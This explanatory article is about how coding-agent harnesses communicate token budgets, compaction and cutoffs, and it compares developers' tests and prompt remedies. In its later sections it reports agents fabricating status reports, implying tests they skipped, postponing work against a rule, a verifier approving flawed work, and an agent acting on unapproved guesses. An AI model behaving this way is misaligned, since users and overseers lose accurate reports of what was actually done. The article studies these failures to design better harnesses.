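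The analysis should also account for the grouping of runs by task. Nabi and colleagues drew 136 tasks at random from their list, allowing duplicates, kept all the runs of each task they drew, and recalculated the difference. They repeated this 5,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the condition labels within each task 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced a difference at least as large as the observed one.

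Busch and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is simpler and uses only the items where two conditions gave different results. When they compared Claude Code with their own harness using Opus 5.5, the results differed on only three scored questions, and the same harness did better on all three. Three tosses of a fair coin land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value was 0.25. A drawback here is that the test treats questions from the same session as independent.

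### Tests that developers have disclosed

Anthropic's April postmortem describes an injected instruction that passed its tests but still did damage. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses "to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

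While investigating user complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 3% is a drop in percentage points or a relative decline, and it doesn't give the number of runs. Either way, a drop this small is hard to detect. By the formula above, distinguishing a 70% success rate from 67% takes about 3,760 independent runs per condition. The original tests may also have used the wrong tasks, since the drop appeared in only one of the broader evaluations.

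Removing lines one at a time can miss effects that depend on several lines. If two instructions both ask for brevity, deleting either may change little because the other remains. Anthropic reported a combined effect of this kind, attributing the loss of quality to the length limits "in combination with other prompt changes". A developer who uses a token counter, a cost warning and an instruction to be efficient should also test a version with all three removed.

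Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues the line-by-line ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and it restricts instructions written for one model to that model. It will also test changes that might reduce quality for longer and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, because differences between the internal and public versions had helped hide the bug that deleted reasoning.

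Three months later, Anthropic reported removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced a rule limiting code comments to "one short line max" with an instruction to write code like the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found requests with contradictory instructions about documentation, and concluded that Claude had to think about how to reconcile them.

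This is consistent with the April result, because the models were newer and Anthropic was removing restrictions instead of adding one. But "no measurable loss" is only as reliable as the evaluations behind it, and the length limits had also passed Anthropic's tests at first. Anthropic published neither the scores nor the number of runs. It also moved the detailed instructions for verifying code out of the system prompt and into a separate file that Claude loads when needed. Claude might now verify its work less often without getting a lower coding score, so it would be useful to also count the checks it runs.

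Yee, in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs*, describes a similar cut at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The company removed about 66% of its system prompt as models came to need less direction. Cursor relies heavily on A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, because standard evaluations tend to contain harder problems than users typically bring. When it tested which tool descriptions to leave out of the prompt, it tracked token use, cost, latency, failed tool calls and how much people used the agent. None of these would directly reveal a skipped test suite, which a user may not discover for weeks, so an A/B test of a budget notice would also need the command logs.

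Ramp Labs' experiment is the only one of these company tests that examined a budget notice. Ramp Labs published the full notice, so other developers can compare it with a placebo message, try several balances in it, and count the checks the agent runs each time.

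## Choosing what to tell an agent about its limits

If an agent stops early after seeing a token counter, its developer can hide the counter, show it only near the limit, explain it, or add reassurance. The developer can also change the harness so that reaching the limit does less damage. The choice depends largely on whether the agent faces a real cutoff. An agent has little use for a countdown if its harness compacts the conversation, but if the harness will kill it at 80,000 tokens, it may need to save its work first.

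| Option | What the harness does | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the count | Keeps the balance to itself | Anthropic's experience, without rates | Agent can't plan around a real limit |
| Show it near a real limit | Adds a warning at a threshold | Developers' practice, without comparisons | Too late to change the plan |
| Explain the limit | States what happens at the limit | Anthropic's advice; small gains for search agents | Explanation has to match the harness |
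| Reassure the agent | Adds text about ample room | Anthropic's and Cognition's experience | False when room is short |
| Compact automatically | Summarizes earlier conversation | Wide use in long sessions | Lost details |
| Lower effort or enforce a cap | Limits spending outside the prompt | Measured savings for caps | More early stops, or fewer solved tasks |
| Require evidence in reports | Asks for skipped work and proof of finished work | Anthropic's tests, without figures | Doesn't make the agent do the work |

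### Hiding the count or reassuring the agent

Anthropic advises developers using Claude Fable 5 to avoid showing the model explicit token counts where possible. If the harness has to show them, Anthropic suggests adding "You have ample context remaining", followed by instructions to keep working and not to propose a new session because of context limits. Anthropic hasn't published data on how much either approach helps.

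Cognition had a harder problem with Sonnet 4.5, because it doesn't mention showing the model any token count that it could have removed. Instead, it forcefully instructed the model not to wrap up early. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, so Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

Cognition's other workaround was to enable the million-token window but cap use at 200,000 tokens. After 190,000 tokens, the model's estimate of its used space would then be 19% rather than 95%. This workaround probably no longer works, since Anthropic now lists Sonnet 4.5 with only a 200,000-token window. Anthropic's newer models have a million-token window by default, so a developer can compact at 200,000 tokens without misstating the window size.

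A harness that removes a counter's old balances partway through a session may break the session. When the harness sends earlier reasoning back to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's servers check that the messages before it haven't changed, and Anthropic warns that the servers can reject the request if those messages have changed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends the self-clearing system messages for such reminders, because the harness leaves the old copies in place and the model no longer sees them.

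### When a warning saves work

The case for telling an agent its limits is strongest when software will end the run whether or not the agent is ready. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of an open-source program that manages coding agents, describes an agent that writes one more file and starts one more tool call just before the program kills it.

Suppose a shop's software has a function that returns a product's price in dollars, and 12 files use it. A user asks an agent to make the function return cents instead. Reading the code and changing the function takes 45,000 tokens, and updating each of the 12 files takes another 5,000, so the whole job takes 105,000. But the harness ends the run at 80,000.

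Without a warning, the agent updates seven files before the harness kills it. The other five still treat the price as dollars, so they display a $19.99 item as $1,999. The program doesn't crash, and the user gets no closing message.

With a warning, the agent can put its edits on a separate branch, restore the working version and list the unfinished files. If this takes 3,000 tokens and the agent may be about to start another 5,000-token update, the harness should warn it once 8,000 or fewer tokens remain. The table compares this threshold with a warning at 20%, after which the agent gets one last turn to save.

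| Warning | Files updated | Tokens used | What the user has |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 7 of 12 | 80,000 | Wrong prices in five files |
| At 8,000 tokens left | 6 of 12 | 78,000 | Working shop, saved edits, list of remaining files |
| At 20% left | 4 of 12 | 68,000 | Working shop, saved edits, list of remaining files |

The agent updates one fewer file with the well-timed warning and three fewer with the 20% threshold, Bernstein's default. A percentage threshold also leaves more tokens unused as budgets grow. With a budget of 5 million tokens, the 20% threshold would stop the agent with a million left.

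The harness can save some of the work itself, but it can't check whether the edits make sense together. In this example, SWE-agent's automatic submission of existing edits would deliver the version with the wrong prices. Keeping every run on its own branch protects the shop, but the next agent then has to work out what is left to do.

Knowing about the cap from the start would help the agent more than any late warning. It could add a second function that returns cents, leave the old one in place, and switch the files over one at a time, so that the shop would work wherever the run ended.

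### Making a notice clear and accurate

Bernstein also shows the agent its balance on every turn, which goes against Anthropic's advice for Fable 5. Its sample line gives "tokens left: 18,420 of 64,000", then "$0.42 of $1.50" and "steps: 7 of 30". The agent has to guess whether $0.42 is the amount spent or the amount left, and if it guesses wrong, its estimate of the money left is off by 66 cents, nearly half the budget.

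Bernstein records how much budget remains when agents finish. Low figures don't prove that agents use the countdown, although Bernstein treats them as proof. They could also occur because the program instructs agents to finish at 20%, and even an agent that ignored every notice would end with little left. Comparing these agents with ones that don't see the countdown would provide better evidence.

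A token count that starts out correct can also become wrong. With Anthropic's task budgets, a harness that does its own compaction has to report how much of the budget the agent has already used, or the countdown restarts from the total. An agent that had used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget would then read that it had 128,000 left instead of 83,000.

A good notice also explains what happens at the limit. For a harness with compaction, Anthropic suggests telling the agent that its context window "will be automatically compacted as it approaches its limit". This gives the agent a reason to continue, and the statement stays true however full the window is.

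Anthropic has a similar note for long documents and code files that Fable 5.1 writes at its two highest effort settings. The note gives the token limit for one reply, says that thinking counts toward it, and warns that a user whose reply gets cut off will have to start over. According to Anthropic, the note makes the model's thinking much shorter. But it also tells the model not to draft the whole text twice, which may account for most of the effect.

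Warnings can even encourage checking. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reports in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that it injected time warnings to get its agent to finish the work and start verifying it. The agent had a real time limit in that environment. LangChain notes that ordinary coding usually has no strict limit, so the same message in an everyday harness would often be false.

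There is less reason to tell an agent its limit when a cutoff does little damage. In the program-repair experiment, where each attempt was a complete program, announcing the cap didn't improve the success rate over a placebo. Training may change this, since the models that Lamb and colleagues trained to respect a stated budget solved more tasks within it than untrained ones did. For an untrained model on short tasks, a silent cap is simpler. For a change across many files, a warning is worth testing even if the average success rate stays the same, because that rate doesn't show whether an unfinished change was saved safely or left the code broken.

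### Making room and controlling cost

Compaction removes the most common reason for a countdown, since a full context window no longer ends the run. But OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, that each compaction can drop details such as why a fix failed. An agent that has lost this detail may use thousands of tokens retrying the fix.

A summary can also leave out the agent's admission that it hadn't done something. If the agent noted before compaction that it hadn't run the full test suite, but the summary contains only "fixed the login bug", the agent may imply in its final report that it tested the fix. Anthropic recommends an instruction to keep open items, rejected approaches and exact constraints in the summary, and to stay closer to the user's words than to the model's own explanations.

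A model's own notes don't easily replace a compaction system. When Cognition relied on Sonnet 4.5's notes instead of Cognition's own compaction system, performance fell, partly because the model paraphrased the task and left out important details. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built ways to recover what a summary misses. OpenAI added an experimental feature to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. Anthropic's hosted agent service stores the full session log outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it.

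Compacting an agent's history early to save money may not be worthwhile. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens when Fable 5.1 rereads cached text, 2.5% of its normal input price. At that rate, rereading a 200,000-token history costs 5 cents per step, which is cheap compared with repeating a failed fix.

Developers should retest these remedies when they change models. The context resets that Anthropic used with Sonnet 4.5 used extra tokens and added delay and complexity, and Anthropic said they had become "dead weight" with Opus 4.5.

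To reduce cost, a developer can lower the effort setting without mentioning a shortage to the agent. A prompt isn't a reliable replacement for this setting. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. However, the model stops early more often at low and medium effort. Anthropic suggests using medium effort while a person is planning with the agent, and raising it when the agent will work unattended for a long time.

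An enforced cap limits how many tokens a runaway session can use, but a small cap can also lower the success rate. On the QuixBugs programs, Nabi and colleagues found that the model resolved 63.0% of runs with room for one attempt, 70.8% with room for two and 82.4% with room for four. Anthropic recommends setting its advisory budgets by measuring typical tasks without a budget and starting at the 99th percentile of their token use. This is a sensible starting point for enforced caps too, since only about 1% of runs would reach it.

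A harness could also end a run when the agent predicts that it won't succeed. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. Designers would have to weigh that saving against any stopped runs that would have succeeded.

### Asking for evidence of finished work

With any of these options, an agent may still fail to report that it skipped a test. For long runs with Fable 5, Anthropic recommends telling the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before it reports progress. The instruction also requires the model to say which steps it skipped and to show the output of failed tests. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them.

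This is the most promising result here for a prompt-based remedy, although the guide doesn't give the rate before or after. The instruction targets claims that no tool result supports, such as when Claude called a revenue report "verified end-to-end" without running it. It adds only a few dozen words to the prompt and doesn't depend on why the agent skipped the step.

The instruction for Fable 5.1 goes further on missing work. If part of a task is blocked, the model should finish the rest and "say exactly what you left out and why". Anthropic adds that the user decides whether to reduce the task. A report that follows both instructions might read: "Login tests: 14 of 14 passed. Full suite: not run, because the test database was unavailable."

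The agent's stated reason is the least reliable part of such a report, since agents can give false reasons for what they did. The harness can check the number of tests automatically by comparing the report with its command log.

A written rule against postponing work doesn't always stop an agent from doing it. In a developer's account published by O'Reilly, a model kept postponing work to later releases despite such a rule, and once even cited the rule to justify it. Another time, it told the user it would postpone two code-review concerns unless the user wanted them fixed now, then filed both as postponed in the same reply. Even when an agent lists all its unfinished work, it may have no good reason for leaving it.

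A second agent can check the first one's work. Anthropic finds that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than a model criticizing itself. But verifiers need careful instructions. In earlier tests, Anthropic's engineer watched Claude, acting as the checker, find real problems, conclude that they didn't matter and approve the work.

### False reassurance and hidden instructions

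"You have ample context remaining" is true at the start of most sessions, but it can become false if a developer puts it permanently in the system prompt. An agent with a 200,000-token window and no compaction would still see it after using 195,000 tokens, and might start a long reply and run out of space before finishing. The harness can avoid this by including the statement only while enough room remains. Anthropic's later wording for Fable 5.1, "Do not stop because the context or session is long", is an instruction and doesn't state how much context remains, though following it close to a hard limit could still lose work.

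Users also need accurate information. Suppose a harness sends the pricing agent a warning to wrap up but doesn't show it to the user, and the agent replies, "The price function now returns cents, and I've updated checkout and invoices." Both statements are true, but the user may think the whole job is done and release the code. The harness could prevent this by showing the user the warning, or by ending with a line such as "Stopped at the token limit; six files remain."

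In *Proceed Without Asking*, a 2026 complaint about a hidden line concerning the user rather than the budget, Milco describes Claude Code acting on its own guesses and heading in directions Milco hadn't approved. When Milco asked why, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt that began with a statement that it was operating autonomously. The paragraph also included the line "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task", but Milco was present and running Claude Code in manual mode.

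The agent on Milco's work account denied having any such text, but a search of the Claude Code program file there found the paragraph in two places. Milco concluded that Claude Code adds it only under certain settings, so the denial may have been accurate. The search is good evidence that the text exists, and an agent's ability to reproduce it suggests that the harness had sent it in that agent's session. The evidence that the line caused the unwanted actions is weaker, since Milco didn't compare sessions with and without it. To counter the line, Milco wrote a standing instruction that contradicts it and tells the agent that the user is watching and can answer at any time.

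The paragraph is identical to part of the passage that Anthropic recommends for reducing Fable 5.1's unnecessary stops. If the model stops at midnight to ask "Shall I apply this?", an unattended job waits until morning. Anthropic tells developers to keep the exact wording of the sentence that says the user isn't watching, because that sentence produces much of the effect.

This explains why a developer would want the line in an overnight run, but not why Claude Code would send it while a user is present. Anthropic notes that stopping for a reply suits people who work alongside the agent. It also warns that the paragraph can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, which fits Milco's complaint.

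Claude Code could add the line only in unattended sessions. It could instead use a sentence that is true whether or not the session is attended, such as "If you ask a question, work stops until the user replies." This gives the agent much the same reason to continue without making a claim about where the user is. It might work less well than the original wording, but nobody has published a comparison.
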